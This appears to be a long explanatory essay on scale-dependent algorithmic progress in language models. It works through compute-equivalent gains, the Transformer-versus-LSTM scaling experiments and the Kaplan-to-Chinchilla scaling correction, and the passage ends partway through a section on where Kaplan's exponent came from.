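# Scale-dependent algorithmic progress, and whether AI insights can be found without frontier compute

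## What it means for an algorithmic gain to depend on scale

Algorithmic progress in AI means that, over time, better methods or data reduce the computation developers need to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Some methods save the same proportion of computation in every training run, small or large. Others save a much larger proportion in large runs than in small ones, and some do the reverse. The difference matters when asking whether the leading AI companies, which publish little about how they train their models, are ahead because they know methods that nobody else knows or because they have more computers.

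*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) presents proprietary "secret sauce" and scale as competing explanations for why some developers lead. Its statistical model adds separate terms for compute, progress shared across the industry, and the individual developer. This works well if a good method multiplies the value of everyone's compute by the same amount. But if a method doubles the value of a small company's compute and multiplies the value of a large company's by a hundred, the large company leads because of both the method and its size, and its lead can't be split into a separate part for each. The large company may also have needed its size to discover that the method works.

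### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each addition or multiplication during training is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of them is the run's training compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also uses it. By this rule, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Frontier compute means the compute of the largest runs at a given date. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought (August 2026), uses figures of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP for the present.

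Loss measures how badly a model predicts. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. A loss of 3.4 corresponds to a typical probability of one in thirty for the right token, and a loss of 2.2 to one in nine. Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability between "tea" and "coffee". *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls the part that no amount of compute removes "irreducible loss", and interprets it as the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the text itself is. The rest is reducible loss. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) makes the same distinction.

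A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size or data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described the loss of language models as a power law in each of these quantities. With a constant added for the irreducible loss, the version for compute reads

L = E + A·C^(-a)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, E the irreducible loss, A a coefficient that sets the starting height, and a the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The formula assumes that the developer spends each budget sensibly, with a good balance between the size of the model and the amount of text.

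With the invented values E = 1.8, A = 101 and a = 0.1, a run of 10^18 FLOP ends at a loss of 3.4, of which 1.6 is reducible. A thousand times more compute halves the reducible part to 0.8, which lowers the loss to 2.6. Another factor of a thousand lowers it to 2.2. Each halving of the reducible part takes the same multiple of compute, which is why developers talk about compute in powers of ten.

On a log-log plot, reducible loss against compute is a straight line with slope -a, but total loss bends as it approaches E. Finding the slope therefore requires subtracting E first, and E has to be estimated because it can't be observed directly.

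### The gain from a better method

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for different kinds of improvement. They designed it for additions to a finished model that take little compute, such as teaching it to use a web browser, but it can be applied to any method. To calculate it, researchers train a model the new way with compute C, then estimate the compute C' that the old way would need to reach the same performance. The gain is C'/C. A gain of 5 means that the old method, which researchers call the reference algorithm, needs five times the compute to match the new one.

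Suppose first that the new method has the same scaling exponent as the old one and merely a lower coefficient, B in place of A. The log-log plot then shows two parallel lines. Horizontal distance on such a plot is a ratio of compute, so the horizontal distance between the lines is the gain, and parallel lines keep their distance. In symbols, the old method with compute C₁ and the new one with compute C₂ reach the same loss when A·C₁^(-a) = B·C₂^(-a), which gives

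C₁/C₂ = (A/B)^(1/a)

Compute does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gain is scale-invariant. When the exponent is small, a slightly lower coefficient is enough for a large gain. With a = 0.1, lowering the coefficient by 7 percent roughly doubles the value of every FLOP. In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example of what he calls a "compute multiplier". A twofold multiplier cuts the cost of one coding score from $10 million to $5 million, and the cost of another from $100 million to $50 million.

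Now give the new method a larger exponent, b. Its line falls more steeply and the distance between the lines changes all the way along. The same algebra yields

C₁/C₂ = (A/B)^(1/b) · C₁^(1 - a/b)

and compute has entered the right-hand side, raised to a positive power. The gain is scale-dependent, and it grows without limit for as long as both lines stay straight. The table continues the invented example. The old method keeps its values, and the new one has B = 254 and b = 0.125.

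| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Gain, read at the old method's budget | Gain, read at the new method's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 5.82 | 6.31 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10^16 | 4.34 | 4.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 3.40 | 3.23 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10^21 | 2.60 | 2.40 | 10 | 18 |
| 10^24 | 2.20 | 2.05 | 40 | 100 |
| 10^26 | 2.05 | 1.94 | 100 | 316 |

In the top row, at 10^14 FLOP, the new method is worse, and a researcher who tried it only at that budget would go back to the old one. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, so the practical question is whether they cross within the range of budgets that people use for experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) defines a "compute-dependent" advance as one that gives small benefits, or even does harm, at the baseline budget and gives large benefits at a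 bigger one.

Their definition covers only gains that grow with scale. A gain can also shrink if the new method flattens the slope, as the research institute Epoch AI notes in a newsletter essay on software progress. If we swap the labels in the table, so that the steep line is the old method and the flat line is the new one, the new method saves about two thirds of the compute at 10^14 FLOP, saves nothing at 10^16, and wastes compute at 10^18. This could happen with any method that helps a small model with a difficulty that a larger model overcomes without help. A shrinking gain is as scale-dependent as a growing one, and misjudging it is worse for a laboratory that tests methods on small models and then trains large ones.

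Real curves can be irregular in other ways too, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a general function of compute. This definition allows for a gain that shrinks before it grows. The gain can also be undefined if the old method stops improving at some level, because no amount of compute would then let it catch up.

### One gain, two budgets

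The last two columns of the table give different gains for the same pair of methods because they use different conventions. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's budget and find the larger budget at which the old method would match its loss. Gundlach and colleagues fix the old method's budget and find the smaller budget at which the new method would match its loss. At 10^21 FLOP, the first convention gives a gain of 18 and the second gives 10. Both conventions are sound, and they give the same gain at a given loss. For example, the old method reaches a loss of 2.05 at 10^26 FLOP and the new method reaches it at 10^24, so the gain is 100. Davidson's convention lists that gain under 10^24 FLOP, while Gundlach's lists it under 10^26.

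If the gain is the same at every scale, the choice of convention makes no difference. If it varies with scale, the two conventions give the same figure only where the algorithms' performance curves cross and the gain is 1. At frontier budgets, their figures can differ by a factor of three or more. A claim that a method "gives a tenfold gain" is therefore incomplete without a reference algorithm, a compute budget, and a statement of which algorithm that budget applies to.

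The measured gain also depends on the choice of reference algorithm. Suppose a laboratory adopts the new method at 10^21 FLOP and then, with no further ideas, trains larger models until it reaches 10^24. Its gain over the old method at its own budget rises from 18 to 100, which looks like years of inventive work, although its gain over the method it was already using stays at 1. This is one reason for caution about long-run totals such as the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues were aware that progress could change the exponents as well as shift the curve, but their preferred model represents it as a shift.

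### Measuring a gain

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic gain with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component from a system, or reverts it to an older version, to see what it contributes. To express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, they train the model with and without the component and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. This gives the gain at only one scale. Forethought points out that a single test would be enough for a method already known to be scale-independent, while a scale-dependent method needs tests at many scales. In practice nobody knows beforehand which kind they have, so they have to test at several scales to find out.

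Comparing methods at several scales can still mislead. Each method has settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), whose best values change with the size of the model. If researchers tune the new method carefully at every size but let the old method's settings get further from their best values as size increases, the old method's line comes out too flat and the gain appears to grow. If they instead neglect the new method in this way, they can miss a real difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues list uneven tuning among the chief weaknesses of their own experiments, and nearly all other experiments of this kind share it.

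The choice of performance measure also matters. Loss is convenient because it falls smoothly, but customers care whether a model can write working code. Davidson and colleagues compute gains on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and warn that a method with a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the compute.

### Finding, validating and profiting

People who say that algorithmic progress "needs compute" may mean the compute needed to find a method, to validate it, or to benefit from it. Each case below calls for separate answers to these three questions. Sanderson and colleagues make part of this distinction when they say that their classification concerns the scale at which a method is shown to work, and that the idea may well have come from a small experiment. Epoch AI likewise separates having an idea at a small scale from learning whether it works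 at a large one.

Finding an insight means arriving at the idea and noticing that it has promise. This can take almost no compute if the idea comes from theory or luck, but it takes much more when the curves cross. A laboratory that screens hundreds of candidates at 10^14 FLOP and keeps those that beat its current method will discard the new method in the table. Gundlach and colleagues raise this only as a possibility. Forethought adds that larger experiments make a growing gain easier to spot against a baseline that others have spent years tuning. More compute can therefore replace some of the good judgement that researchers would otherwise need.

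In principle, a researcher could predict the crossing from runs well below it by comparing slopes instead of single results. In the example, the new method's deficit shrinks from 0.49 at 10^14 FLOP to 0.19 at 10^15 FLOP. Whether this works for real methods depends on how smooth the curves are and how well the tuning holds up across scales, which varies from case to case.

Validating a method means gathering enough evidence to risk an expensive run on it. This uses research compute, which is the compute that goes into experiments, including failed ones, rather than into the final training run of a released model. The difficulty is extrapolating from smaller tests to the final run. Suppose a laboratory estimates the new exponent at 0.125 when it is really 0.12, with the crossing still at 10^16 FLOP. The gain at an old-method budget of 10^26 will be 46 instead of 100. That is a large error in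 the forecast but no reason to cancel the run. A line that bends above the tested range is more serious because it could turn a gain into a loss, and only larger tests can rule it out. A test as large as the final run would defeat the purpose, so every laboratory stops short of that. How far short it can safely stop is an empirical question, and the answer changes as final runs get bigger.

Benefiting from a new method means using it in a run where it makes a worthwhile difference. If the inventor publishes everything, including the code, a university group and a company can have the same knowledge of the method. But the university group, which trains at 10^18 FLOP, gets a gain of 2.5, while the company, whose old method would have needed 10^26 FLOP, gets a gain of 100.

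A method can have any combination of the three needs. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is the obvious candidate for a method that proved useful far above the scale of its first experiments. A rule for setting the learning rate, by contrast, might take hundreds of costly runs to work out but then work just as well for a student with a single graphics card.

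## From LSTMs to Transformers

Before the Transformer, most language models were recurrent neural networks, and the best-known kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). Sanderson and colleagues had already suggested that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM might grow with compute when Gundlach and colleagues tested this on text. Their study was first posted in November 2025 and later presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Unless otherwise stated, the numbers below come from its latest version, which revises several of the original figures.

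### How each architecture uses earlier text

A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time. It keeps a fixed-length list of numbers called the hidden state, and at each token it computes a new state from the old state and the token. A network with 256 numbers in its state uses the same 256 numbers to summarise ten tokens or ten thousand, and it can't retrieve anything the summary left out.

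An LSTM treats part of this state as a memory that changes gradually. In the variant that Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, use as their starting point, each number in the memory follows the rule

c_t = f_t · c_(t-1) + (1 - f_t) · z_t

where c_(t-1) is the old value and z_t is a candidate for the new one, computed from the current token and the previous state. The "forget gate" f_t lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old value remains. Training teaches the network when to keep a value and when to overwrite it. Keeping one for long is hard, though. If the gate stays at 0.99 for 500 tokens, less than 1 percent of the original value survives. At 0.999 about 61 percent survives, but then that place in the memory can take in very little that is new.

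The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation, has no such running summary. It computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, a Transformer language model compares that token's query with the key of every token up to that point. The comparisons become weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form,

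Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d_k) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. If "she" refers to a name 500 tokens earlier, a large weight on the name brings its information forward in a single step. In a recurrent layer the same information has to survive 500 updates.

Attention is also better suited to graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do many calculations at once. An LSTM leaves a GPU partly idle because it has to finish token 499 before it can start on token 500, whereas a Transformer in training processes all positions together. Compute-equivalent gains don't include this advantage, because they count FLOP and not the time taken to perform them. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM in time and money was therefore larger than the figures below.

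The lead may grow with scale because a stronger model's remaining errors depend more on text further back. A weak model improves mostly by learning common words and short phrases, for which the last few tokens are enough, and a fixed-size state can hold those. A stronger model has already learned these words and phrases. Kaplan and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. In contexts of 1,024 tokens (the context is the text available to the model), their LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Gundlach and colleagues found a growing gap with contexts of only 128 tokens.

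Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the compute it needs rises with the square of the context length. By the formula that Kaplan and colleagues use, attention over 8,192 tokens adds about 67 percent to the compute needed to run a model whose layers are 1,024 numbers wide, but only 17 percent at a width of 4,096. At a fixed context length, this overhead shrinks as the model gets wider, which is another reason for the transformer's gain over the LSTM to grow with size. Longer contexts give attention more useful text to draw on, but they also increase the compute it needs.

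### The scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained both on C4, a public collection of web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest runs took on the order of 10^17 FLOP. The whole study ran on eight GPUs.

The experiment's main Transformer has the refinements that have become standard since 2017. A second version, the Retro or Historical Transformer, reverts four of them. The LSTM has a single layer, which the researchers widened from 32 to 384 units. They took most of its settings from a 2017 study by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who had carefully tuned LSTMs just as the Transformer appeared. But they removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. Web text is plentiful enough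 to make dropout unnecessary, and removing it lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

The researchers searched a coarse grid of learning rates at four or more model sizes in each family, then a finer one. They fitted a power law relating the best learning rate to model width and used it to set the rate at every size. Each family got the same amount of tuning, which reduces the risk of a false difference in slope, although the learning rate is only one of many settings.

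For each family, they then took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the points above 10^16 FLOP. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these slopes, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its gain over the LSTM by about 2.4. The Historical Transformer had nearly the same slope as the modern one, so the later refinements can't explain the difference in slope between the Transformer and the LSTM.

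At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. Models at this level are very poor, since their total loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 200 for the right token. At a reducible loss of 2.5, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77-fold. This is somewhat above the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to the same transition and the 20- to 50-fold gain that Sanderson and colleagues estimate at around 10^19 FLOP.

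The first version of the study, whose LSTMs stopped at 11.2 million parameters, gave 6.3, 26 and 91 for the same three comparisons. A modest change to the experiment thus moved the results by a tenth to a quarter. That is reassuring for the small runs and for 2017, but less so for later budgets, because the fitted points cover little more than one order of magnitude of compute and 2023 budgets are about five orders of magnitude above them.

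### The gain at the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and report a gain of 1,309 for the Historical Transformer over the LSTM. The numbers that follow are recalculations of this gain under both conventions from the previous section, using the rounded values in the paper's table of fits.

With a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP each, the LSTM's reducible loss is about 1.625 times the Transformer's. The LSTM's loss falls slowly with compute, with an exponent of 0.067, so it would need roughly 1,400 times as much compute (1.625^(1/0.067)) to match the Transformer. The Transformer's loss changes faster with compute, with an exponent of about 0.089, so cutting its compute by a factor of only about 230 (1.625^(1/0.089)) would raise its loss to the LSTM's level.

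| Model held at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Compute the other model needs for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Historical Transformer | LSTM: 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | about 1,400 |
| LSTM | Historical Transformer: 5.7 × 10^19 FLOP | about 230 |

Rounding explains the difference between 1,400 and the published 1,309. The extrapolation is so long that changing the LSTM's exponent alone by 0.0001 moves the result by about 9 percent.

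The two rows differ sixfold because they measure different things, not because of rounding. The first row gives how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 Transformer, and the second gives how much compute a Transformer would save somebody who would otherwise have trained an LSTM of that size. The published 1,309 belongs with the first row, even though the paper's formal definition of a gain leads to the second. The first row is arguably the more natural choice for a history of AI, because developers in 2023 were training Transformers at such budgets and nobody was training LSTMs there. But it also relies on the longer extrapolation, which assumes that the LSTM's line stays straight up to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, around eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiment.

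### Do Transformers pay off only at large scale?

Some older evidence supports the common claim that LSTMs beat Transformers in small models and that Transformers are worth using only in large ones. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained both architectures at Amazon to predict upcoming sound in up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but the Transformers improved faster with compute. Halving the reducible loss took 33.7 times more compute for a Transformer and 63.5 times more for an LSTM (scaling exponents of 0.197 and 0.167). They concluded that the Transformer would eventually be more efficient if the trends continued. This is the crossing pattern from the previous section, in which small experiments favour the method that is worse at large scale.

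In the newer experiment on text, the Transformer is already far ahead in tiny runs. Refinements made after 2017 account for some of the 7.9-fold gain, but probably not most of it. In the first version of the study, the small-scale gain was 6.3-fold with those refinements and 4.7-fold without them. If we extend the two fitted lines backwards, they cross at a total loss of about 7.5, where a model gives the right token a probability of roughly one in 1,800. Such a model has learned almost nothing, and the fits may not hold at such small scales. A researcher comparing the two architectures on text at any sensible budget would have picked the Transformer.

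The two studies differ in too many ways to say why only one found a crossing. Predicting the next fraction of a second of sound may depend mainly on the sound just before it, which would suit an LSTM. Droppo and Elibol also describe one learning-rate schedule for all their models, while Gundlach and colleagues tuned the rate for each family. In both studies, the Transformer's slope is steeper than the LSTM's. The speech results imply that the gain grows by a factor of about 1.5 for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's budget, compared with 2.4 for text.

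So for text, the common claim is wrong about which architecture wins. It is half right about the size of the win, because a lab that measured a gain of 8 in a small run would have had no reason to expect a gain in the hundreds at 10^22 FLOP unless it had also measured the slopes.

### The compute used to find the Transformer

The idea of replacing recurrence with attention needed little or no compute. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed it and started the effort to test it, according to a note on contributions in the original paper. The paper's main arguments for attention are that information travels between distant tokens in fewer steps and that more of the work can run in parallel. Both can be worked out with pen and paper.

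The tests were small too. Vaswani and colleagues used one machine with eight GPUs. Their base model took 12 hours and 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, and their big model took three and a half days and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The paper's experiments come to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in all. Existing translation systems had used far more, up to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP in the paper's own comparison, or about thirty times as much as the Transformer experiments together. The research took more compute than the published runs, since the note on contributions mentions "countless model variants", but nothing in the paper suggests that it needed frontier compute.

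Even within this narrow range, model size affected how good the new method looked. On English-to-German translation, the base model scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, scored 26.4 and used 23 times as much compute. On English-to-French, where the training set was eight times larger, the base model scored 38.1, below every earlier system in the comparison. The big model scored 41.8, above all of them. Somebody who had tried only the base model on English-to-French could reasonably have lost interest in the method.

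The three needs for compute therefore differed for the Transformer. Finding the method and validating it for translation took a single machine days or weeks. Measuring how much it improved large language models took much larger training runs. Those who could afford such runs benefited most, even though the method was public from the start.

### Objections to the measured slopes

Gundlach and colleagues raise most of the objections to their experiment themselves. The first is that their models are tiny. They reply that the studies that originally explored many of these methods used similar or only slightly larger scales. They add that their Transformer exponent, 0.093, is close to those of Porian and colleagues, who found values from 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. This is decent support for the Transformer's line, but there is hardly any literature to compare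 the LSTM's with. Exponents also vary a great deal between studies. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 for Transformers with a different tokenizer and different data, which differs more from Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer exponent than their LSTM exponent of 0.067 does. We can therefore learn much about the two architectures only by comparing them within one study, on the same data.

A second objection is that the AI industry has spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while LSTMs went out of fashion before anybody had done the same for them. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope, and that finding them would take extensive searches at every model size, which become too expensive for large models. They respond that they put equal effort into tuning both architectures, which is a good defence of the small-scale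 comparison. But the Transformer's default settings already contain the results of earlier searches, so equal tuning now doesn't make up for the work LSTMs missed.

The use of a single layer is also open to challenge, although it was the right choice for the sizes tested. The researchers found that two layers did worse at both the smallest and the largest of those sizes, and had a shallower slope. One layer also fits a rule from Droppo and Elibol, who got the best results from LSTMs with 256 units of width per layer. But by that rule, an LSTM of about 4 billion parameters should have around 20 layers, so extending the one-layer line to 2023 budgets assumes a much shallower model than the rule recommends. A deeper LSTM might have done better at those budgets, in which case the gain of 1,309 is too high.

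The short context could bias the result either way. With 128 tokens, the Transformer has few distant words to use, so a longer context might widen the gap. But in training the LSTM, the researchers traced its errors back through only 32 tokens at a time. The LSTM could carry information further than that, but it got no direct training signal about what to carry, while the Transformer learned from all 128 tokens. This handicap might matter more as models improve, which could explain some of the difference in slope. Repeating the experiment with longer contexts and full error tracing would resolve this, and would take little compute at these sizes.

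### Modern recurrent models

Newer recurrent models suggest that the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer comes from how people built recurrent networks before 2017, not from recurrence itself. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that allows parallel training. The study trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, mostly with contexts of 8,192 tokens. At every budget in this range, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM, is a co-author, so a replication by a group with no stake in the result would be welcome.

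xLSTM's lower loss throughout the range makes a slope deficit as large as the old LSTM's unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the two slopes are equal. If xLSTM's exponent were 0.026 lower than the Transformer's, as Gundlach and colleagues measured for the old LSTM, its reducible loss would have worsened by about 31 percent relative to the Transformer's between the smallest and the largest budget. To still be lower at the largest budget, it would have had to start 24 percent below the Transformer's.

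Beck and colleagues attribute most of xLSTM's advantage to its way of combining information across tokens, which takes less compute than the Transformer's. When they compared the best models for each compute budget, the two architectures had about the same loss at the same number of parameters, but a given budget could train a larger xLSTM. As the context grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best Transformer for a given budget became smaller, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size. Longer contexts can therefore make the Transformer less compute-efficient relative to a modern recurrent model, even though it had beaten the old LSTM at using distant text.

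Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, worked with models closer to the original LSTM. They treated the whole chain of hidden states as one large system of equations, guessed all the states at once and corrected the guesses together. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a simple token-by-token computation. To keep the amount of computation manageable, they had to simplify the connections inside the LSTM. They then trained adapted LSTMs with 7 billion parameters and reported perplexity (another way of expressing loss) comparable to that of Transformers of similar size. By the fits in the worked example, a one-layer LSTM at 10^21 FLOP should have a reducible loss about 50 percent above the Transformer's, too large a gap to call comparable. A match at similar size is weaker evidence than a match at equal compute, and it doesn't show how quickly loss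 falls as compute grows. Still, the result suggests that the exponent of 0.067 describes one old design and may not apply to recurrent models in general.

If so, part of the gain credited to the Transformer depends on the LSTM not having been improved. The same Transformer has a much smaller gain over the recurrent models of 2025, and none in the comparison by Beck and colleagues. Nobody could have made that comparison in 2017, because researchers had not yet found a practical way to train such recurrent models at the necessary scale.

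## The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers improved the performance of Transformers by changing only how they divided a training budget between model size and the amount of text. We can calculate this gain at any budget from a published loss formula, unlike the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. The change also corrected a mistake, and later studies have worked out where the mistake came from and how little compute it would have taken to avoid it.

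### Two rules for dividing a budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about C = 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed compute budget, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. The best size is somewhere in the middle, because a model that is too small can't learn everything it could from the text, and one that is too large is trained on too little text to set its parameters well.

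Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that larger models learn more from each token. They concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively little text and stop well before the loss levels off. By their rule, the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the amount of text grows as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text.

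Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that model size and training tokens should grow about equally with compute (C), each roughly as C^0.5, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens (*EfficientLLM*, 2025). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

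Developers no longer follow either rule. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer with many users also has to pay to run the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. By the refitted loss formula described below, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much text and about 30 percent more training compute, and each use would cost about half as much. Developers have therefore moved to training smaller models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

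### Calculating the gain

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain by assuming that the loss formula from the Chinchilla study is true:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. The original fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To find the best split of a budget, we replace D with C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives

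αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, shifting a little compute from text to model size gains exactly as much as it loses. When developers always use the best split, the reducible loss falls as C^(-0.154). Turning this around gives the least compute that can reach a loss L:

C' = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L - 1.69)^6.5

The last step is to use the loss formula to compute the loss that Kaplan's allocation reaches with a budget C, then find the budget C' at which Chinchilla's allocation reaches the same loss. The gain is M(C) = C/C', as a function of the budget used with Kaplan's allocation.

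For example, under Kaplan's rule, a budget of 10^23 FLOP goes to a model with 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens of text. The loss is 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.37 = 2.12. Most of the reducible part comes from the shortage of text, so making the model larger would hardly help. The best split between parameters and tokens reaches the same loss with 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventh of the compute.

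However, the original constants imply that the best model at 10^23 FLOP would be trained on about 78 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the study's own rule of 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula. Its constants (E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366) imply about 19 tokens per parameter at the same budget. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with these refitted constants.

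| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters, Kaplan's rule | Tokens, Kaplan's rule | Gain M(C), original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 50 million | 3.3 billion | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10^19 | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 | 2.4 |
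| 10^23 | 220 billion | 75 billion | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 46 | 17 |

The gain grows with scale under both sets of constants, but the refit cuts it by about a third at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and by almost two thirds at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues use 3.7 for 2023, but 2.4 is probably the better figure. Even 3.7 is small next to the gain they attribute to the Transformer. The bottom row is little more than a calculation from the formula. The largest models in the Chinchilla fit had a little over 16 billion parameters, so every row from 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP onwards extrapolates to larger models. Nobody would train a model with 6.4 trillion parameters on 260 billion tokens, or one token for every 25 parameters, without first checking whether more text would help.

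The loss curves for the two rules also differ from the crossing lines in the worked example. On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, the Chinchilla rule gives a straight line, and Kaplan's rule gives a curve that comes down to touch the line near 10^19 FLOP and then bends away. As compute increases, the gain therefore shrinks to 1 and then grows. The curves can't cross because the calculation assumes that the Chinchilla allocation is the best possible.

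### A mistake that cost nothing at small scale

Near 10^19 FLOP, the two rules give almost the same model size. With the original constants, the best size is about 230 million parameters, against 270 million under Kaplan's rule, and the losses differ by less than 0.002. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) puts the random error of a loss measurement at about 0.002 for its better-trained models, so no single comparison at this budget could have shown which rule was better.

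Loss also changes little near the optimal model size. At 10^20 FLOP, Kaplan's rule recommends a model about twice the optimal size, but this wastes only 10 to 18 percent of the compute. The error in the exponent wastes a large share of the compute only when the rule is used to extrapolate a long way, and extrapolation is what the rule was designed for.

A direct test could still have detected the difference. Depending on the constants, the formula gives a loss under Kaplan's rule that is 0.01 to 0.03 above the best achievable at 10^20 FLOP, and 0.03 to 0.06 above it at 10^21 FLOP. These gaps are many times the measurement error. Two well-tuned runs at 10^21 FLOP, one for each rule, would have taken less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the Chinchilla model.

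### Where the wrong exponent came from

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had caused the mistake. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, suited to very long runs, at every budget. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and several others. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, first reproducing the mistake and then removing its possible causes in turn.

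| Experiment | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setup close to Kaplan's | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each budget | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size instead, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

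The first row corresponds to Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues adjusted this to 0.73 because they knew their batches (the amount of text processed per training step) were too large for small models.

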